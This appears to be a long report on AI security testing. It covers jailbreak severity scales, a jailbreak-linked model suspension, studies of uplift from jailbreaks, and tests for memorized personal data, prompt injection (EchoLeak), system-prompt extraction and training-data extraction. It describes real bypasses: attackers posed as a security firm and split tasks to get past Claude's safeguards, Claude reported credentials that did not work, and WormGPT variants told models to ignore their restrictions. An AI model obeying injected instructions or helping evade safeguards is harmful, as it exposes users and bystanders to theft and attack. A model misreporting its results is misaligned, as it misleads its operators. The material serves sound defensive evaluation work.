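In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the new text. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

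| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: attacks about as capable as the model could manage with no safeguards |
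| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | No improvement on existing tools; ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Combining the scores | The sum sets a minimum, which raters may raise | Severity (gain and scope) plus likelihood (deployment and discovery), with gain limiting the result in both directions |

The two frameworks differ most in how they define a large gain. Anthropic's top score describes what the attacker receives, whereas the Forum's describes how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak releases. These are nearly the same for a very capable model. But a jailbreak can remove every safeguard from a weak model and still give the attacker nothing better than a free tool would. The Forum's framework has to rely on its zero rule to handle that case.

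The Forum also lets capability gain cap the final rating. Anthropic adds the scores together, so a technique that gives only a modest gain can still be rated high if it is broad, easy and public. A cap prevents this, but it makes the rating depend more on capability gain, which is the hardest score to measure.

The Forum's baseline includes what attackers can already buy on the black market. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain is zero unless the model's version is better. Scope gets its maximum score of 3 when one jailbreak works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. That requirement is low compared with FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

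Both frameworks ask raters to judge how likely misuse is, with little data on what attackers do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on two decades of software scoring. Many software flaws with high scores are never exploited, which is partly why software security now has a separate system, EPSS, to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. EPSS relies on records of past exploitation, and nobody has comparable records for jailbreaks.

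### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three weeks before Anthropic published its scale, the US government and Anthropic disagreed in public about how serious one jailbreak was. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the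 next day.

Most of the detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. The company first called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

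The government cited national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". His letter indicates that the government wanted changes, but it doesn't show how dangerous the government thought the outputs were. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

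Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* sides with Anthropic. It calls the jailbreak minor at most and the US response outsized, but admits to very limited knowledge of the specifics. It says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

Anthropic's comparison is the right kind of evidence, and on the company's own scale a gain of zero would make the finding CJS-0. But the company had good reason to want that answer, and its post doesn't report how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw on every try saves an attacker far more work than one that finds it once in fifty tries, though both "could" find it. Knowing where the flaws were also made it easier to confirm that a weaker model could find them.

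Someone who accepts the whole comparison could still worry that the jailbreak exposed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, even if its outputs were harmless. Those safeguards were the main thing separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. If a plain rewording got past them once, another might get further. Neither scale measures this risk directly, since both grade what a technique unlocks. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that the Amazon technique got through only requests of that kind.

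The fix also fits Anthropic's account that the output was minor. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. The filter therefore took little away from attackers, though it may have reassured the government. It also made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary users, because it rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

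An outside researcher, with much less power than a government, is normally the one who disagrees with a developer about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes laboratories that listen to reports but contest how serious they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale would give both sides the same questions to answer, but it would not settle who does the scoring. A developer that rates its own jailbreaks can understate their severity, mainly by scoring capability gain too low.

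### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

The Forum's top score assumes that a jailbroken model can work about as well as an unrestricted one. In 2025, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Grading a bomb recipe rigorously is difficult, so they made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. If $u_0$ is the model's normal accuracy and $u_J$ its accuracy once a jailbreak has got it to answer, the tax is

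$$\text{tax} = \frac{u_0 - u_J}{u_0}$$

One study tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found that they consistently reduced accuracy, by as much as 92%. A drop that large would cut a model's accuracy in mathematics from 90% to about 7%.

The loss makes sense for attacks that disguise the request. A question that has been encoded, translated or placed inside a long story may reach the model with details missing, and the model has to spend effort undoing the disguise. A stronger model should lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion about leading models. Both findings can be true because they concern models from different periods. The later one is the safer assumption for a current system.

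Even on the older models, an average jailbreak tax understates what a skilled attacker can get. Someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one will try several jailbreaks and keep the one that degrades the answers least. A novice can't do that and may follow a wrong answer because it sounds confident. The tax therefore protects the public mainly from people who lack expertise, and only while models are weak enough that jailbreaks make their answers worse.

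### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even when an answer is entirely correct, a person still has to carry it out. Hong and colleagues reported the most direct test of this step in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone, and asked them to carry out laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was how many novices completed the whole sequence of tasks.

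Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet (6.6%). People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a further analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a modest reduction and more than a doubling.

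The main result is too imprecise to establish that language models gave novices no uplift. A simple 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about nine percentage points worse with language models to six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the novices' chance of success. If the true rate had doubled, to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase only about a quarter of the time. To measure the effect on such a rare outcome precisely, researchers would need many more participants or an easier final task.

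The trial also cannot show what newer models would do, because the participants used those of mid-2025. It cannot show the effect on trained biologists either, whose starting chance of success is much higher and for whom a small improvement could matter more. Hong and colleagues compared people with and without language models, not people with jailbroken and ordinary answers, so the result does not measure a jailbreak's effect. It does show that a high score on written biology questions can be a poor guide to success in the laboratory.

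### Cases of real misuse

Real attacks also provide some evidence of harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

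The campaign is also hard to grade by uplift. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, so a rater who looked at any one output might reasonably have scored its uplift near zero. The gain came from running so many steps at once with so few people. Claude also claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. A fair grade would have to compare the whole operation with what a team of the same size could have done without the model.

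The security company SlashNext reported in July 2023 that criminals were selling WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said that it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that had no refusal training and so needed no jailbreak. Researchers at Cato Networks found in 2025 that newer products using the name ran on Grok and Mixtral, with instructions telling the models to ignore their restrictions. The old and new versions did much the same job for buyers. A perfect defence against jailbreaks on commercial models would have stopped only the product that used Grok's service.

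The most recent case is harder to classify. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to plan and run security tests. Criminals have used it to attack real organisations. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and that some attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Its summary of the alert does not establish whether anyone bypassed a model's safeguards or used a model without any. Better refusal training would help only if the model had safeguards to bypass.

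### "The information is public anyway"

People often object that a chatbot's dangerous answer only repeats what anyone can look up. This is sometimes true, and both severity frameworks account for it with their zero rule, since an answer adds nothing if a scanner already finds the flaw or the recipe is in a library. The biology trial also gives the objection some support, because novices with only the internet completed the laboratory work about as often as those with language models.

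But the objection compares only facts, and an attacker often lacks skill or time instead. For example, when a software company publishes a security fix, the flaw becomes public, but turning it into a working attack still takes both. For this reason, Anthropic permits a good deal of vulnerability finding on Fable 5 while trying to block the automatic writing of exploits. A model that writes the attack in minutes gives uplift even if every fact it uses is public. So does one that answers follow-up questions when an attempt fails, which a textbook can't do.

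The objection that a particular answer is public can be tested by asking whoever raises it to produce an equally complete and correct version with a search engine in a stated number of hours. The jailbreak hardly matters if that takes twenty minutes, but if it takes an expert three weeks, the tester learns very little from knowing that the information is public. The objection never applies to private information, such as a tenant's new address that exists only in the lettings agency's mailbox.

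## Testing for leaks of private information

Tern could expose a tenant's new address in three ways. The address may have been encoded in Tern's weights during training, so that Tern reveals it in answer to a question. Tern may read the address in the agency's mailbox and pass it to somebody who should not have it. Or a model may infer the address from what the tenant has written about other things, even if the address is nowhere in the system.

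Each route needs its own remedy. To keep the model from revealing a memorized address, the developer has to retrain it or filter its answers. The agency can stop a leak from the mailbox by changing what Tern may read and send. Nobody can delete an inferred fact beforehand, because no copy of it exists until the model works it out. A good test result on one route is therefore not evidence that the other two are safe.

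Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, draw a more detailed map with five kinds of incident.

| What happens | Whose data | Who may see it | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer repeats training data | A user, or a bystander with data online | An innocent or malicious user, or an innocent bystander | Store of data |
| Whole chats get out through poorly understood consent or a breached provider | The user | A bystander, a court or a malicious third party | None directly |
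| Chats or retrieved documents leak through the model's inputs and outputs | The user | A malicious third party | Autonomous agent |
| The model infers someone's age, location and so on from available text | A bystander | A malicious user | Inference engine |
| The model gathers scattered public facts about someone | A bystander with public data | A malicious user | Search engine |

The first row is memorization, the third is a leak from the model's context, and the last two are forms of inference. The third row names only the user as the victim, but with Tern the victim could also be the tenant, who has never used it. The second row involves no attack on a model, but it can supply data that a model later memorizes. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years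 for those who did not opt out. Business customers were exempt. An agency employee who pastes a tenant's email into a personal chatbot account may therefore put the address it contains into a later model's training data.

Mireshghallah and Li also sorted 1,322 privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorization or with protecting chats by cryptography, and less than 8% with the other three categories on their map. As a result, tests for memorized details are much further along than tests for other privacy leaks.

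### Asking for a named person's details

The obvious test for memorization is to give the model a person's name, ask for their email address or phone number, and check the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They searched mC4, a public collection of web text, for passages that contained exactly one name, one email address and one phone number, then questioned three multilingual models trained on mC4, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the name, and others also gave the phone number when asking for the email address, or the reverse.

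The largest model gave the right email address 172 times, for about 0.06% of the prompts, and the right phone number 12 times. Most of these hits are not evidence of memorization. Of the 172 addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses in which the part before the @ sign was almost entirely a copy of the name in the prompt. A model that has learned how people usually form their addresses can produce these without having seen them. The phone hits were all in Russian, and in every case the prompt already contained the number as part of the person's email address.

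To control for such cues, the researchers measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away. For a prompt $p$ and a target $s$, such as an email address,

$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

after removing differences of formatting. Suppose that the prompt asks for the address of Maria Lopes. If the true address is maria.lopes@gmail.com, the part before the @ sign has an overlap of 1. If it is skylark77@gmail.com, the longest shared string is "ar" and the overlap is about 0.2. The controlled result is the hit rate among targets whose overlap falls below a threshold $\tau$:

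$$HR(\tau) = \Pr(\text{hit} \mid c(s,p) < \tau)$$

The average overlap in the name test was 0.36, and below that level the hit rate was zero in every language. Hits also tended to have high overlap, though the pattern was weaker, when the prompt was the hundred tokens that came just before the detail in the training text. With these prompts, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses, and the average overlap was 0.90 for the hits and 0.50 for the misses. Many of the phone hits came from prompts that already contained a fax number or an extension differing by a digit or two. The models also did well on high-overlap addresses that had never been in their training data, which is perhaps the clearest sign that a raw hit rate measures guessing.

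Discarding guessable addresses can also discard real leaks. A model may have memorized maria.lopes@gmail.com, but the test would not count it because the address could also be guessed. The controlled rate is therefore a lower bound on memorization. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any real address as a leak, whether the model copied it or followed a pattern, because a real person's contact detail is exposed either way. That is right about the harm to the person, but it is less helpful for assessing the model. Anyone who knows Maria's name can try the obvious address without a model, so such a guess gives an attacker almost no extra help. An attacker also can't tell which answers are right when only 0.06% of them are.

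A tester who cannot see the training data can still control for lucky guesses by asking the model the same questions about two groups of people with similar names, one whose details were public before the model's training ended and one whose details appeared only afterwards. Correct answers about the second group are lucky guesses, so only a higher rate of correct answers about the first group suggests memorization.

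### Measurements that check against the training data

Most of the good measurements come from older open models, because only for those can outsiders look up what the training data contained. Makhlouf and colleagues used seven models with up to six billion parameters. All had learned from the Pile, a public collection that includes the Enron emails, roughly half a million messages from the failed energy company. With prompts aimed at contact details, one of the models wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses in 5,000 answers. Only 27 were real Enron addresses. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were real. A test that counted plausible-looking details would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold. (It is also possible to undercount, since the researchers checked only against Enron and not the rest of the Pile.)

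Prompting the same model with a blank email header produced 172 real addresses, six times as many as the targeted prompts that asked for the details, probably because the header resembles the start of the documents the model learned from. How often an address occurred in training mattered even more. Across all runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred fifty times or more. An address in an email signature gets copied into every reply, so an agency's own staff are more exposed than a tenant who wrote to it once.

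Phone numbers are hard to guess from names, so they make a cleaner test of memorization, provided the tester calculates how often a guess would succeed. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) compares three open models with a hypothetical guesser who takes the first six digits from the model's own answer and picks the last four at random. Depending on the model, the guesser would produce a real number 4.1% to 6.9% of the time. The new numbers the models produced were real 20.8% to 40.7% of the time, five to six times as often, even though the guesser was given six digits, so the models have memorized some phone numbers.

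An attacker who has part of the original document does better still. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from the Pile, each containing a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before that detail and allowed it 32 tries per document. As a control, he repeated the query with text from an unrelated document, and he counted a leak only if the unrelated text did not produce the same detail. Of the 500 documents, 83 leaked (16.6%). For email addresses alone, the rate was 21.3%, compared with 26.7% before the control. The rate was about three times higher in code and configuration files than in prose.

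The 21.3% rate is hard to reconcile with a rate that falls to nearly zero once cues are removed. The studies used different models and text, and Maricato's study drew 32 random outputs where the multilingual study took only the most likely one. The controls also differ. Maricato's excludes addresses that the model writes regardless of context, such as a well-known company's help desk. It does not exclude an address that the model builds from a name in the preceding sentence, because the unrelated document lacks that name. Some of his 83 leaks could be such addresses.

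In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional model with 1.1 billion parameters that they had just fine-tuned on the Enron messages. They first removed prompts that contained any other email address, but kept those that contained names. Of 3,000 email addresses, 213 (7.1%) had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 tries, as did 5 of 3,000 phone numbers.

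That model had just been fine-tuned on those emails, which matters for any business that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. It assumes the attacker has a copy of the training documents with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered their release. Before fine-tuning on the Enron data, one eight-billion-parameter model filled in 1.4% of the email addresses correctly. Afterwards it filled in 40.5%, and for phone numbers the rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9%. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound, since few attackers have all of the text except the personal details.

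Much less is known about the leading commercial models. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran the same tests on more than 120 models and found that the privacy score fell between successive versions in six of seven model families, though in one of them by only 0.21 points. The largest drop was from 91.1 for GPT-4o to 69.4 for GPT-5. The score averages four tests: one asks for Enron email addresses, one checks continuations of legal texts, and two examine the model's judgement about privacy. The 21.7-point drop can't be read as a measure of extra leakage, because a more capable model is also better at guessing that an Enron employee's address was probably first name, dot, last name, and a test without a cue control can't distinguish such guesses from memorized addresses.

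### What European regulators ask

None of these rates is zero, so a developer may reasonably ask how low is low enough. In Europe the question has legal weight. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed it in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and the second is that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

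Regulators are to decide case by case, and they may consider the developer's tests against known attacks, including repetition of training data and inference of personal attributes. The Board gives no number for "insignificant", so it isn't obvious whether the term covers the result of Makhlouf and colleagues, who recovered 2.1% of the 86,689 Enron addresses over 315,000 answers. The words "or by accident" extend the test to ordinary use. A developer who tries only hostile prompts has not covered, for example, a user who asks for a plumber and gets a stranger's home number.

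*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers one way to measure this. It treats personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as a tenant, "phone number" and the number itself. The link counts if the person is identifiable and someone could recover the value by reasonably likely means. By this definition, a tester should look for links about particular people as well as copied passages. The cue problem also applies here, because a value the model guesses from a name is not evidence of a link. The Board's opinion does not settle how to treat such guesses.

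### How a hidden instruction moves data out

The opinion concerns what a model retains from training. Tern, however, reads the agency's mailbox afresh for each request, so the agency has to protect the mailbox whatever is in the weights. The main danger is prompt injection. An outsider's hidden instruction can move data out only if the model reads text that the outsider can write, can reach private data, and has some channel to the outside. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

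A leak needs a channel that carries the data out, and this is the condition people most easily overlook. In June 2025, Aim Security made public EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could fetch that email along with internal documents, and the instructions could make it put internal data into a web address in its reply. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot did not send a message in the usual sense. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

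Models vary enormously in how often they obey such instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts on 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in thirty, succeeded, some by accessing data without authorisation. Participants could make most of the agents break most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. In the newer Gray Swan figures reported by iAfrica, the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

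The agency's attacker can send perhaps twenty emails. If his attempts are independent, each of the last five adds no more on average than each of the first fifteen, so a 2.3% success rate within 15 attempts becomes at most about 3% within 20. Against the Nvidia model, he would very probably succeed. These conversions are rough because the published figures cover prompt injection generally, not just theft, and because the attacker sees only what reaches his own inbox, so he learns less from failure than a contest participant does.

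A 3% chance that a determined attacker succeeds may be tolerable for a booking assistant, but it is clearly too high when the leak could reveal the address of someone hiding from an ex-partner. This is a reason to change the conditions Tern works under as well as the model. Tern has to read outsiders' emails to do its job, but the agency can limit its access, have a person approve what leaves, and stop the agency's software from loading links and images in Tern's replies.

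### Getting the system prompt out

The user can also be the attacker, usually trying to extract the system prompt from the model's context. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this works on 41 commercially available models. The attacker is an AI agent that can send any text through an ordinary chat API and read the replies, but has no information about the prompt, the underlying model or its defences. It chooses among 28 hand-written techniques and learns which ones work on each target, with up to 20 attempts per model.

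For most targets, nobody outside the company knows the true system prompt, so the researchers could not check the answers directly and tested their consistency instead. The agent extracted each prompt several times, sometimes repeating one technique and sometimes switching. Software measured how similar the results were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, and the researchers counted an average of 0.7 or more as success. By this measure, extraction succeeded on all 41 models, and a single direct question was enough for 33 of them.

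The 100% figure overstates how much the models revealed. Only Grok reproduced its prompt word for word. Twelve models gave detailed paraphrases with specific rules. The other 28 (68%) gave what the researchers class as weak paraphrases, which contained a name and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless. A model with no system prompt could write that, and would write much the same thing each time. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those kept doing so however they were asked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy.

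The method was checked where possible. xAI has published Grok's prompt, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity with it. The prompt extracted from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.94 against a copy that others had recovered from the program's files. In experiments with a known prompt, more consistent extractions were also more similar to the true prompt. These checks make the method believable for systems known to have a long, detailed prompt, which are the easy cases. For a model that may have been given no instructions, a high consistency score needs to be compared with the score the same model gets when its system prompt is known to be empty.

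Telling a model to keep its prompt secret did little to protect it. Across four leading models of early 2026, the instruction lowered the average similarity of the extracted text to the real prompt from 0.719 to 0.676, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity rose slightly. Listing the known attack techniques in the prompt lowered the average to 0.587. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request did better than the full attack with three attempts (0.801 against 0.756), but the attack did better with five.

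Anthropic wrote in the post introducing its draft severity scale that techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt are not cybersecurity risks, that it does not intend to prevent them, and that it publishes the prompts itself. Zheng and colleagues disagree, arguing that a prompt shows an attacker the exceptions to a model's rules and so helps in planning a jailbreak. That is plausible, but similarity scores don't measure whether a leaked prompt helps an attacker, and a rule that works only while it is secret is a poor safeguard anyway.

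Anthropic's position is also easier to hold for its own prompts, which it writes knowing that people will read them. A customer who puts a password or a tenant's door code into a system prompt creates a real risk of leaking it. The sensible policy for Tern is to assume that every user can read the system prompt and to leave out anything they should not see.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a model can infer private information about people without having memorized any data about them. They collected 520 real Reddit profiles and asked language models to infer attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex from the comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the model was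 about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human investigators.

A model helps an attacker here almost entirely by making it practical to repeat a simple inference at scale. A careful reader can guess someone's city from their complaint about a particular tram line, but very few people would do that for ten thousand strangers.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of test to study defences. The model gets one author's public comments and makes three guesses for each attribute. Its accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the score from guessing the most common values without reading the text, much as the name test needs a cue control. If there are six age bands, three random guesses include the right one half the time, and a single guess at sex is right about half the time.

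More recent work has moved from guessing people's attributes to identifying them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) uses models to link pseudonymous writing to identities. According to the paper, earlier methods needed structured data, a map of who knows whom, or a technical flaw to exploit, while a language model works from ordinary prose. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) instead gives models a scholar's full name and main affiliation and asks them to build a profile.

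*Profiling for Pennies* also found that web search can greatly change how often a model refuses. Qwen3 Coder, an open model, refused 96.67% of the requests without search and none with it. The profiles it produced with search scored only 8.2% for facts, although the scholars had been chosen because they have a lot of reliable public information. A refusal rate measured on a model without tools is therefore very weak evidence about the product people will use, and a product that never refuses may still produce poor profiles.

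Inaccurate profiles can also harm whoever the model mistakes for the target. Even a minor accurate detail can help an attacker. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and websites often ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten a password.

### Testing Tern

The tenant's new address is no use for testing memorization, because a model trained before her recent move cannot have memorized it. Tern could memorize tenants' details if the developer fine-tunes it on the agency's old correspondence. To test for this, the tester can first add emails from 200 invented tenants to the correspondence, each with a phone number whose last seven digits are random. Some numbers should appear once and others fifty times, as a number in an email signature would. After fine-tuning, the tester asks the new version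 for each tenant's number a hundred times. Someone who knew the other digits and guessed the last seven would have about a 0.2% chance of getting even one number right in all 20,000 attempts, so a hit almost certainly means that Tern has memorized the number. The tenant's name gives no clue to the number, so the tester doesn't need to control for other hints in the prompt. The tester has to delete the invented emails before training the version that staff will use.

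The mailbox test uses a copy of the agency's system with invented tenants. The tester sends emails of the kind the former partner could send, and staff accounts ask Tern to summarise them in the ordinary way. The log should record four things for each trial:

- whether Tern read the email;
- whether it opened the tenant's record;
- whether it tried to put the address into anything that could leave, including a link or a calendar invitation;
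- whether the address got out.

Recording only whether the address was sent would hide a serious weakness. If Tern drafts forty replies containing the address and staff stop all forty, the success rate is zero, but the tenant's safety depends on nobody approving a draft in a hurry. To keep an attacker who sends twenty emails below a 5% chance of success, the leak rate per email has to be under about 0.26%. Supporting a claim that the rate is this low takes roughly 1,170 trials without a leak, and the claim covers only attacks like the ones tried.

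Some of those emails should contain no hidden instruction. For example, the former partner might write that he has a parcel for the tenant and ask where to send it. A helpful assistant could put the new address in its reply without anyone having attacked it. A filter for injected instructions won't catch this because the email contains none, so the approval step has to prevent the leak.

Attempts to infer private information are more likely to come from a member of staff. Someone might ask Tern which applicants for a flat seem to have children or to be ill, and Tern could work it out from a mention of school hours or hospital appointments. The tester can write pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one contains such hints, then ask the question directly and also ask Tern to rank the "reliable" tenants. Tern may well refuse the direct question. In the ranking, the tester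 checks whether the applications with hints are placed lower than the matching ones without them.

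## Testing whether training data can be extracted

The novelist in Tern's third threat model can easily compare Tern's replies with her own book, but interpreting the comparison is harder. Tern might complete a sentence because it memorized the book or because the sentence was easy to guess. It might also fail to complete a sentence it memorized if she prompts it in the wrong way or too few times.

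Researchers define successful extraction in several ways, and a result under one definition doesn't carry over to another. In discoverable extraction, the tester prompts the model with the start of a real training passage, and the software picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). The test succeeds if the output matches the rest of the passage exactly. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage as extractably memorized if an attacker who has no training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. Probabilistic extraction measures the probability that the model produces the real continuation when the software draws tokens at random, as most products do.

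### Fifty tokens as the prompt, fifty as the target

Most published figures come from one test, which *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard method in both research and developers' release reports. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (about 38 English words), and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

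The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the chances it gives each correct token. If it gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 95% chance, the chance of an exact match is only $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%. An attacker would need about 13 samples on average to get a match. Thirteen samples contain at least one match only 65% of the time, and it takes 38 to raise that to 95%.

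| Average chance per token | Chance of all 50 | Samples expected before a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 2 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

(The average here is the geometric mean, which gives the correct product.) So a model can predict a passage quite well and still almost never reproduce it. The chance of reproducing a passage also shrinks as the passage gets longer, so attackers don't extract a whole novel in one reply.

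Greedy decoding can miss passages that random sampling would produce often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model with 13 billion parameters produced the exact continuation of one passage with probability 14.3%, but its greedy output differed slightly from the book, so the standard test would record that passage as not extracted.

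### Allowing for small differences

Tests that require an exact match also miss some extractable text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found passages of *Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B would practically never reproduce exactly but would often reproduce with a trivial change, such as an extra space after a dash. In one case the probability of a near-exact copy was at least 78%. The extra space would hardly matter to a rights holder, but a filter that blocks only exact copies would let the passage through.

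Near-verbatim measures therefore allow a few differences. The usual one, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If $x$ is the prompt and $B_\varepsilon(y)$ is the set of all texts within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target $y$, the near-verbatim probability is

$$p_\varepsilon = \sum_{v \in B_\varepsilon(y)} p_\theta(v \mid x)$$

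This sum has too many terms to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000, replacing at most two tokens of a 50-token target already gives more than $10^{12}$ variants. Sampling is possible but slow, since reliably estimating a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use beam search instead. At each step the software keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations and drops the rest. At the end it adds up the probabilities of those that finish close enough to the real text. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Because the search drops some variants, the total can be too low but never too high.

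They applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. For the probabilistic tests, they counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

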